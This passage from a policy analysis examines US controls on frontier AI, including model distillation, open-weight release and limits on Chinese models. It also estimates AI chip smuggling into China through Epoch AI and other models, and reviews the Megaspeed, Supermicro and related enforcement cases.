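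Existing law is poorly suited to preventing distillation. A model's answers are ordinary text that the laboratory sells to millions of people, and American copyright generally doesn't protect text without a human author. A laboratory can sue over broken terms of service or false accounts, but a judgment is hard to collect in China. The Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April 2026, would have officials identify foreign groups that extract the features of closed American models and would allow sanctions against those groups. Sanctions could cut an offender off from American suppliers, but officials would first have to distinguish copying from heavy use.

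Better customer checks would make large distillation campaigns more expensive. They can't stop distillation completely, because a laboratory that sells answers can't prevent every customer from training on them. Chip controls still matter, since the developer of a student model needs computing power to train it, but distillation lets the developer get more out of its chips.

### Could the laboratories form a cartel?

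Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't need an agreement with each other to keep the weights of their best models private, because each makes money by selling access. Withholding access from foreign customers is harder, because a laboratory that does so loses their business. How much its refusal achieves depends on how soon those customers can get an equally good model elsewhere.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. American government evaluators have found longer gaps, according to National Law Review. In May they put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July they judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a model from about six months earlier. But Opus 4.6 came out in February and GLM-5.2 in mid-June, little more than four months apart.

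Suppose a laboratory would earn 10 a month from the customers it refuses, and an open model catches up after four months. If the laboratory withholds its model for a year, it gives up 120 but denies those customers a comparable model for only the first four months, so each of those months of denial would have to be worth 30. If it withholds the model for four months and then sells it, it gives up 40, and each month of denial has to be worth only 10.

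A cartel could therefore sustain a short delay much more easily than a permanent refusal. Even a few months could be valuable for a model like Mythos, because software companies could use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic had already held Mythos back from wide release over its hacking abilities, and OpenAI similarly staged its release of GPT-5.6. An agreement between competitors to delay release would still raise the antitrust problems of any joint refusal to sell, unless the government ordered it.

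The four-month lag is an average, and it could be longer for the dangerous abilities that a cartel would most want to withhold. It might also grow if laboratories managed to stop distillation. But the developers of open models have little reason to join a cartel, and one that stays out is enough to end the members' exclusivity. Publishing weights attracts users to a company that can't yet sell the best model, and a company like Alibaba can sell those users computing.

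### Open release and limits on Chinese models

The strongest practical argument for open weights is that nobody can switch them off. The June order would not have affected a Canadian hospital that ran an open model on its own servers. The hospital could also keep patient records on site, adapt the model to its own work and pay no fee per answer. Researchers can examine an open model in ways that the owner of a closed one may not allow, and competition from open models holds down prices.

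The main objection to releasing a model's weights openly is that the developer can't take them back. Users can remove the model's safeguards with a little further training, and the developer can't see how people use it. The added risk depends on what existing open models can already do. A model that adds nothing to them adds little risk, while the first open model that could do what Mythos does would add a lot. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks instead.

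American restrictions on open release would also deny China little, because Chinese companies publish many of the best open models. In mid-2026 Chinese models handled roughly 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Large companies often buy directly from laboratories, so this figure overstates China's share of the whole market. But governments are building on Chinese models too. National Law Review notes that developers in the United Arab Emirates based the K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen, and that Singapore moved its national model to a Qwen base.

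Singh reports that since Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, US policymakers have also considered restricting the use of Chinese models in the United States on national security grounds. Removing the models from the internet would be difficult, but a source at a Chinese laboratory suggested that Congress could make it illegal to download and deploy them. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang opposes restrictions on open models, and the company has signed open letters against them. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, because American businesses that run Chinese models still need chips.

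An American ban on Chinese models would restrict imports, so it would not deny China any technology. It could protect American users from hidden flaws in the models, and it would protect American laboratories from cheaper competition. Banks and government contractors would probably comply, since they already audit their software. Enforcement would be much harder against a start-up that had renamed a Qwen model and trained it further. Small American companies that chose Chinese models for their price would face higher costs than their foreign competitors.

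## Estimating how many chips are smuggled

A control on finished chips can still work if some are smuggled, as long as the number stays small. Customs seizures are a poor guide to that number. By October 2026 Malaysian officials had linked one suspected network to seizures worth over $25 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted about a hundred times as much, $2.5 billion worth of servers, in one scheme.

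Analysts therefore start with the cases that journalists and prosecutors have found and estimate how much more smuggling went undetected. The most detailed attempt is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's, not counting what Chinese firms rent abroad.

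Epoch AI makes two separate estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China, one based on chips diverted from legitimate supply chains and the other on chips reaching users in China, and then combines them.

### Starting from diverted chips

The diversion estimate begins with twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The smallest case involves a college student and six chips. The two largest, Supermicro (141,000) and the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed (111,000), make up almost 90% of the total.

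Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but some could have been in storage, so Epoch AI's estimate ranges from none to all of them reaching China. For Supermicro, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China. Prosecutors specifically trace only $510 million worth there, but allege that most of the servers ended up there. Epoch AI then subtracts roughly another 20% across all the cases to account for inaccurate reports.

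A simplified version of the calculation uses the middle of each range. Supermicro contributes 106,000 H100-equivalents, Megaspeed 55,500 and the other ten cases 28,000, for a total of about 190,000. Taking off 20% leaves 152,000. If these cases represent a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is about 607,000.

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.52 million |
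| 25% | 607,000 |
| 60% | 253,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation repeatedly draws every input at random from its range. It gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the simplified version is fairly close. Most of the spread comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured for chips. Epoch AI based its median of about 25% partly on the detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

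The report's main text gives a range of 10–80% for the detection rate, a crucial input, but a footnote gives 10–60%. The medians are nearly the same, so the central estimate hardly changes. But in the simplified calculation, the footnote's range makes the low end of the total a third higher.

Dividing by a single detection rate also assumes that investigators catch large and small schemes equally often. At a 25% rate, they would have missed about 455,000 H100-equivalents, as many as in four more Supermicro cases. Officials may know of other large cases that are not yet public, since prosecutors published the Supermicro charges long after BIS put a hold on the company's shipments to the front company. Otherwise, that many large schemes might seem hard to hide, because they need thousands of servers from a few well-known makers.

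### Starting from dealers in China

The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of restricted chips and spoke to 25, while the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 dealers for that year. Its range for 2025 is wider, 20 to 200, because fewer journalists reported numbers.

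It assumes that a dealer usually sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It uses a higher upper limit for April to July 2025, when the United States had banned the H20 and one dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips.

For 2024, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips per dealer, or about 118,000 chips. Multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. Epoch AI thinks that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers and that users arrange the rest themselves, which raises the midpoint total to 144,000. The simulation narrows this spread somewhat by letting dealers' volumes vary individually as well as with the market. Its median for both years combined is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

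Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The resulting interval is narrower than either estimate's own. This would be justified if their errors were independent, but the two estimates share some evidence. Several dealers appear in both sets of cases, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the servers the Financial Times found on the Chinese black market in 2025 may include some from the Supermicro case. The interval should therefore probably be wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

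### Why the other estimates are lower

In CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up working cloud companies in third countries, order large numbers of chips from server builders and re-export some of them.

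CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The quantities sellers gave implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. This is weak support for the estimate, because several dealers can advertise the same chips and others may have no chips at all. CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable.

ChinaTalk added its own simulation for 2025 to the CNAS figure for 2024 and got a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 194,000 to 1.3 million. The 2025 median was 240,000 until the Supermicro charges became public. ChinaTalk then raised the simulation's lower bound, which increased the median by 30% to 312,000.

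The table gives the medians as Epoch AI compares them, which differ slightly from the rounded figures above.

| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

Epoch AI's estimates are about 54% higher in both years. Roughly half the difference comes from counting more chips and half from assuming better ones. Epoch AI assumes that 83% of the 2024 chips were H100s or H200s, compared with 67% in the CNAS model, where the rest were older A100s. It assumes that about half of the 2025 chips were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100s. ChinaTalk treated all of the 2024 chips as H100s, which adds roughly 37,000 H100-equivalents to its total.

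The three estimates overlap substantially, but this is less reassuring than it looks because they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI adapted its count of dealers from the CNAS model. If Grunewald and Fist misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, the later estimates are probably wrong in the same direction.

### What came to light in November 2026

Seven months after Epoch AI published its estimate, reporters found much more evidence about the companies around Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. The Information's *How Jensen Huang's Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang* reported that the network's chips were worth at least $7.5 billion and numbered about 240,000, mostly H100s and H200s. Together, they have more than twice the computing power that Epoch AI had allowed for Megaspeed.

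Adding the whole number to the total would be a mistake, because the network supplied Chinese companies with chips or access to their computing power, and the account did not establish how much physically reached China, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026). Some imports may also be counted twice. Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang to move 240,000 Nvidia chips* lists $4.6 billion through Megaspeed and another $2 billion through Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm.

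Reporters have confirmed far fewer chips inside China than the reported 240,000. In *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*, Zhao, Wee and colleagues searched filings that list servers pledged as collateral for loans. They looked up the serial numbers on the manufacturers' websites and identified nearly 400 servers with restricted Nvidia chips, 28 of them with Blackwells. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 3,200 chips, just over 1% of the reported total. This method can find only servers that somebody borrowed against, so the network probably had more.

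Epoch AI's model already assumes that most smuggling had escaped notice, so newly exposed schemes don't necessarily mean that smugglers moved more chips than Epoch AI estimated. The detection rate may have gone up instead.

### Trade records

Two customs offices usually record each shipment between countries, one as an export and the other as an import. Economists compare these "mirror" records to look for misreporting. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

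Smuggling could produce a gap in this direction. US law prohibits sending restricted chips to China without a licence, but receiving them there is legal, so only the exporter has a strong reason to lie. Since July 2025, Malaysia has also required permits for American AI chips leaving the country, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would pay for about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100-equivalents.

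But the gap has several possible innocent causes:

- Import values often include freight and insurance. CFR, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes this as a small markup, so it can't explain a sixfold difference.
- Goods may travel through another port. If Malaysian servers go to China through Hong Kong, Malaysia may record Hong Kong as the destination while China records Malaysia as the origin. CFR notes that trade through Hong Kong has long distorted comparisons of American and Chinese figures.
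- Goods that only pass through a free trade zone may not enter the country's export statistics. In June 2026 customs officers found 72 servers with AI chips in such a zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport, as The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) reports. That shipment was allegedly illegal, but lawful transit goods can go unrecorded in the same way.
- The two countries may classify the same machine differently. The customs heading for computers includes cheap laptops as well as AI servers, as Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* points out.

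Other kinds of fraud also create large gaps between countries' trade figures. Bloomberg's *The $112 Billion Gap Clouding US-China Decoupling* (2026) links a record difference between Chinese and American figures partly to suspected tariff evasion. The Malaysian gap is therefore a good reason to inspect individual shipments but a poor estimate of how many chips are smuggled. It also misses smugglers who ship through other countries or label their servers as toys on both the export and import records.

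Exports to Malaysia are even harder to interpret. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion worth of computers there in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier. TrendForce (2025) relays a report that the final destination of Malaysia's imported AI chips was unclear. Malaysia was also building many data centres of its own at the time.

Records of individual purchases are much firmer evidence, but they cover far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works with public records, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also used trade data to identify 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At about $31,000 a chip, the shipments contained roughly 430 chips, or 0.1%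 of Epoch AI's estimate. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, so its figures can be used to identify smuggling routes but not to estimate how many chips are smuggled.

### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia repeatedly denied in 2025 that smuggling was a problem. When Anthropic warned of large smuggling operations, an Nvidia spokesperson accused it of telling "tall tales". In May, Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence" of chip diversion. In July, the Financial Times reported that dealers had sold at least $1 billion of restricted chips in three months, and Nvidia repeated the denial, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*.

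The company also rejected more specific claims. In October it denied that Megaspeed had Chinese ties, as Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI processors*, reported. In December it said it had seen no substantiation of "phantom data centres" built to deceive it, according to Geo News' *Is China's DeepSeek using Nvidia's banned Blackwell AI chips?*

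It is now clear that some AI chips are diverted. A plea deal in one of the smaller American cases covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. Prosecutors then charged six men within three weeks in 2026 with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, according to CyberScoop. Charges are weaker evidence than a plea, but reporters have since traced specific machines. Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility* describes 22 servers that Dell sold to Aperia, a Singapore company, and that ended up with a Shanghai company founded by Alice Huang. Aperia, which is in Epoch AI's list of cases, denies wrongdoing.

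Jensen Huang had also claimed that Nvidia's largest racks were too big to smuggle. A GB300 rack holds 72 Blackwell chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that one turned up in a Shanghai data centre in November 2026. Its Taiwanese manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed delivering the rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

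Nvidia now makes a narrower claim. In a statement to Congress on 1 December 2026, Huang said the company had followed the law and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. Nothing published so far disproves this, and the Financial Times found no evidence in 2025 that Nvidia knew about the sales. But Nvidia had given Century Litong preferred access to chips, and still listed it as a partner in late November. Century Litong is a Chinese company part-owned by a business that Alice Huang's sister controls.

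The case against Megaspeed is also unresolved. Tom's Hardware's *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* reports that the United States has put the company on a trade blacklist and opened a criminal investigation. According to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025*, Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and Singapore's authorities found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed a crime.

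### Smuggled chips beside China's other sources

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought about as much computing power into China as the country had bought legally from foreign companies since 2020. ChinaTalk estimates the legal purchases at about 460,000 H100-equivalents, which is close to its median estimate for smuggling and well below Epoch AI's. Nearly all of the chips bought legally, such as the H800 and H20, needed no licence at the time. Sales under licence have been much smaller, at roughly 70,000 Hopper chips between August and October 2026.

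Market data for 2026 don't separate legal from smuggled chips. Rest of World's *How Jensen Huang's exit from Nvidia impacts China's AI supply chain* cites figures from the research firm IDC that put Nvidia's shipments in China at 678,000 accelerators in the first half of the year and Huawei's at 572,000. These are chip counts, not H100-equivalents.

A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article provides one possible check on the total. It cites a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. If the official meant 16-bit operations, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, which is not far below the 1.8 million you get by adding up ChinaTalk's figures for smuggled, legal and domestic chips. It equals only half as many H100s if he meant 8-bit operations. The comment doesn't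 specify the bit length or whether the official total includes smuggled chips.

The sources of computing power in the table also differ in quality. Nvidia won't service smuggled clusters, and Chinese chips may perform worse than their specifications. The estimate for rented capacity is the least certain. People in the industry believe that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, but not all of that is for AI. The rows cover different periods, so they can't simply be added up.

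| Source of computing power | Period | H100-equivalents | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million (90% interval) |
| Smuggled chips (ChinaTalk) | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million (90% interval) |
| Legal imports, mostly without a licence (ChinaTalk) | 2020 to early 2026 | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 (90% interval) |
| Licensed Hopper chips, from Nvidia's reported sales | Quarter to 25 October 2026 | about 70,000 | No published range; depends on the price per chip |
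| Domestic chips (ChinaTalk) | To early 2026 | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million (90% interval) |
| Rented capacity abroad (ChinaTalk) | Early 2026 | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |

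## Detecting and punishing diversion

Most smuggled servers are first bought through what looks like an ordinary sale. Nvidia sells chips to a server builder such as Supermicro or Dell, the builder or a distributor sells the finished machine to a data-centre company, and a freight forwarder ships it. If the sale needs no licence, BIS doesn't review it beforehand, so American export law depends on these companies to notice signs of diversion.

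### What each seller has to check

Suppose a Malaysian company ordered a server with eight H200s from an American builder in early 2025. As the exporter, the builder had most of the duties. It had to work out whether the sale needed a licence, screen the buyer against the Entity List and similar lists, resolve any red flags before shipping, and keep its records for five years. Builders usually also ask for a signed statement of who will use the machine and where.

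Nvidia's duty is narrower when it sells chips to a server builder. It has to screen the builder but doesn't have to trace every later sale. It must stop selling if it has strong reason to believe the finished servers are going to a forbidden buyer. A distributor that resells the server to another country takes on the builder's duties, because that shipment is a re-export. The forwarder doesn't have to investigate the buyer from scratch, but it can't carry goods it knows are being diverted. The buyer has to keep to the terms it signed. Since November 2026, sellers may also have to find out who rents the chips.

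BIS can fine an exporter for an honest mistake, while prosecutors must prove that a defendant broke the law wilfully. The threat of a fine gives a large builder good reason to check its customers, but a shell company set up for a few orders has much less to lose.

These checks stop some orders. In October 2023 three men allegedly tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million through phony buyers in Thailand, and 600 of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for China. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, reports that one company's compliance controls blocked the purchase. The men then tried to order another 500 servers, but that deal also failed. Sellers have no general duty to tell BIS or each other about an order they refuse, however, so a rejected buyer can try elsewhere. The older supplier groups addressed this problem by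 having governments notify each other of refusals.

Other checks have failed to catch diversion. A Chinese broker known as William arranged a $120 million order so large that Nvidia had to send its own staff to inspect the site. The inspectors were checking that the equipment was properly installed, not whether it was allowed to be there. Epoch AI counts the 2,400 chips in that order as diverted.

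Nvidia also has few people for this work, given how many resellers its chips pass through. About three dozen of its 42,000 employees handle global trade compliance, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*, which relays a New York Times investigation. Sales staff and outside lawyers presumably do some of the checking too.

### Common signs of diversion

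Prosecutors describe similar features in most of the cases:

- The buyer has no visible use for the equipment. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say the Southeast Asian company that ordered the servers could not have stored or used so many.
- The buyer's stated business doesn't fit the order, as with a Florida property company that bought AI chips.
- The paperwork names a final user in a country such as Thailand, while the real customer is in China.
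- The equipment that auditors see isn't the equipment that the seller delivered.

Honest companies show some of these signs too. A new data-centre company in Malaysia may have a short history, a fast-growing order book and hundreds of servers in boxes because its building isn't finished. A red flag is therefore a reason to ask questions, and the answers help only if the seller can check them independently.

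### The criminal cases

The largest case became public on 19 March 2026, when prosecutors unsealed an indictment against three men connected with Supermicro. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names them as Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun. Liaw co-founded the company and was a senior vice president and board member at the time, Chang was a sales manager in Taiwan, and Sun was a contractor.

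Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang had a Southeast Asian company order $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China. The Associated Press reports that the men allegedly used fabricated documents and staged bogus equipment to get through audits. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, which says that the alleged conduct broke its rules and that it is cooperating.

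On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company. The Department of Justice alleges that he used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling*, 2026). NDTV Profit reports that the servers went through Malaysia and Singapore, where American sellers did not then need a licence, and that one order covered 27 servers with H100s for about $7.6 million. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or roughly 8,500 chips at eight per server.

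Prosecutors date Lui's alleged shipments to 2023 and 2024. His case was not among the twelve in Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate, which is consistent with the estimate's assumption that most smuggling had gone undetected. David Rybicki, a defence lawyer whom Gerut interviewed, says most such investigations take years. The delay weakens enforcement because a Chinese buyer may have used the chips for most of their useful life by the time prosecutors file charges.

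The table adds three smaller American cases. None of the five had produced a reported trial verdict by early December 2026.

| Case | Allegation or admission | What stopped or exposed it | Reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liaw, Chang and Sun | $2.5 billion ordered, at least $510 million diverted | BIS put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the charges | Liaw pleaded not guilty |
| Lui | More than $300 million smuggled | Federal investigation | Under indictment |
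| English, Kelly and Zheng | Attempts to buy 1,250 servers | Both orders failed, at least one because of a company's checks | Arrested or surrendered in March 2026 |
| Ho and Li | 400 A100s shipped through a Florida property company | Law enforcement disrupted two other attempts | Government seeks forfeiture of 50 H200s |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China | Federal investigation | Plea deal |

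### Megaspeed as a test of BIS

BIS opened its investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, in 2024, after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. According to a joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) on 16 November 2026, investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June BIS agents and Singapore police carried out an on-site check and interviewed the company's head, Alice Huang.

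The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, and Commerce paused its own inquiry at Justice's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the joint statement announced no charges.

According to the statement, Nvidia decided in June 2025 to put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told House investigators that the date was October 2025, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia staff had visited Megaspeed's Malaysian sites and found no evidence of diversion, but that some equipment was still in boxes. Teter stopped shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed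 unwilling to let the staff inspect some of them, as IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026) reports.

Whichever date is right, the block did not stop the shipments. Shipping records show that more than $800 million worth of Nvidia hardware reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026, most of it listed as containing Blackwell chips. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a separate count by Bloomberg, which probably covers much of the same hardware. Teter indicated that Nvidia may not have told server builders about its block on companies linked to Alice Huang. If the builders didn't know about the Megaspeed block either, they could have kept filling orders in good faith.

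Adding Megaspeed to the Entity List would have warned them, because the list is public and binds every seller of American goods. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that his department, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to list the company, but that "Commerce has the pen", according to the Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Under BIS's regulations, a committee of several departments, chaired by Commerce, can add a company by majority vote. It is unclear whether the committee ever voted on Megaspeed.

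Commerce may have had good reason to wait, since the Justice Department had asked it to and a listing can alert a suspect and complicate a criminal case. But Megaspeed had known about the investigation since June 2025, when agents interviewed its head. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, ETV Bharat reports.

The listing record fits Trump's explanation. Commerce listed Megaspeed and six linked companies on 23 November 2026, its first new entries since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). It had also held off listing DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT. Shilov (2026) notes in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* that the new entry may still leave a gap for lower-performance chips.

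There is less support for the suspicion that Nvidia slowed the investigation. Teter told the House committee that he asked BIS enforcement officials about the case in 2025, after Nvidia executives met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer. The officials replied that sharing information about an ongoing investigation would be "highly unusual." An unnamed person familiar with the inquiry told the Associated Press that Nvidia had not intervened. Democrats in Congress are still investigating what influence the company had.

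### What remains unproven about Megaspeed

Megaspeed denies any illegal activity and says inspections by BIS, Malaysian officials and Nvidia found no violations, according to Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*. An Entity List entry doesn't prove a violation, because the government needs only reasonable cause to believe that a company threatens American interests, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

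Internal Megaspeed records that Reuters reviewed show how hard that proof could be. They cover 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, with $13.3 billion in contracts for controlled Nvidia hardware. Two entries, for a deposit of $2.12 billion and an order of $1.52 billion, involve Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. But Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* says the records don't show any hardware reaching China. At the time, Chinese companies could rent chips in Southeast Asia with few restrictions, so the Chinese money in Megaspeed's accounts could have a lawful explanation. Prosecutors would have to show that particular machines moved and that someone at the company knew it.

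The December 2026 hearings added little on this point. Jensen Huang told House investigators that he couldn't recall what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed or why Nvidia had stopped selling to it, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). He also said he did not deny reports of chip smuggling, whereas in 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion. The committee's Republican majority wrote these summaries, so they may leave out answers that helped Nvidia.

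Teter said in his interview that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had sent him draft security conditions for H200 sales to China. He said he shared the draft with buyers including Alibaba and ByteDance, collected their edits and, at Kessler's request, presented their position on a call with several US agencies. Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, and buyers can point out conditions that won't work in practice. But these buyers had an interest in weak conditions, and other companies and the public had no chance to comment on their edits.

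Lutnick agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December after withdrawing from an earlier public hearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Frustration mounts on Capitol Hill* (2026). On the evidence so far, BIS detected the problem early but acted slowly. Seventeen months passed between the on-site check and a public listing, during which hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips reached the company.

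### Staff, money and help from other countries

BIS has been short of people for this work. It has usually had about a dozen export control officers abroad, who may each cover several countries and who check all kinds of goods, from aircraft parts to chemicals. BIS has done roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year worldwide, which are visits to see whether a buyer has the goods and uses them as declared. A single large data centre can have thousands of servers to check.

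Congress has given BIS another $44 million for enforcement and related work, and provided for officers in Taiwan and Finland. The administration has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal year 2027. Gerut reports that this would double the export-control workforce, which implies a current staff of about 540.

Penalties have risen faster than staffing. BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor exports to China in the year to May 2026. Applied Materials accounted for $252 million of this, for shipping chipmaking equipment worth $126 million through a South Korean subsidiary. Cadence, which makes chip design software, agreed to pay $95 million. If the total includes both settlements in full, these two established companies account for over 80% of it, so it is weak evidence of how much the government can collect from smugglers.

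American agents also need local help, because they can't search a warehouse in Johor on their own authority. Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan have all acted, mostly under their own laws:

- Malaysia is investigating whether imported chips left the country. The 72 servers that its customs officers stopped at Kuala Lumpur airport had been falsely declared as computer components, according to the OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport*.
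- Singapore investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about where servers were going. In a separate case in February 2025, it charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about the final users.
- Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026, including an Nvidia employee, over an alleged plan to smuggle 74 servers with Blackwell chips to China.

Singapore's prosecutors base their cases on lies told to customs officers or suppliers, so they don't have to enforce American law. This makes cooperation with the United States politically easier. But a smuggler who fills in the local paperwork truthfully may break no local law unless the country has its own permit rule, as Malaysia has had since July 2025.

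### When smuggling pays

A simple calculation shows how likely a smuggler has to be to get caught before smuggling stops paying. Suppose the smuggler buys chips for C and resells them for C(1 + m), where m is the markup. If the scheme succeeds, the profit is mC. If the authorities seize the chips, the smuggler loses C and also pays a penalty of f times C. With a chance p of getting caught, the expected profit is

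(1 − p)mC − p(1 + f)C

This is positive as long as p is below m/(1 + m + f).

Epoch AI's list of cases includes two deals with reported purchase and resale prices. In one, arranged by a broker called Mike, the chips cost $180 million and sold for $230 million. In the other, Leslie Zhou's chips cost about $50 million and sold for $103 million. The Applied Materials penalty was twice the value of the goods, which is also the legal maximum for a large civil case, so f = 2 is a realistic upper figure for a fine.

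| Deal | Markup | Break-even chance of getting caught, no penalty | Break-even chance with f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $180 million to $230 million | 28% | 22% | 8.5% |
| $50 million to $103 million | 106% | 51% | 26% |

With f = 2, Mike's deal would gain $50 million if it succeeded and lose $540 million if it failed, so even a 10% risk of failure should deter someone who cares only about money. Zhou's deal would still be profitable on average at a 25% risk, which is Epoch AI's central guess for the share of smuggling that has been discovered. The true risk of losing the goods is probably lower, because Epoch AI also counts schemes that journalists uncovered after the chips had reached China.

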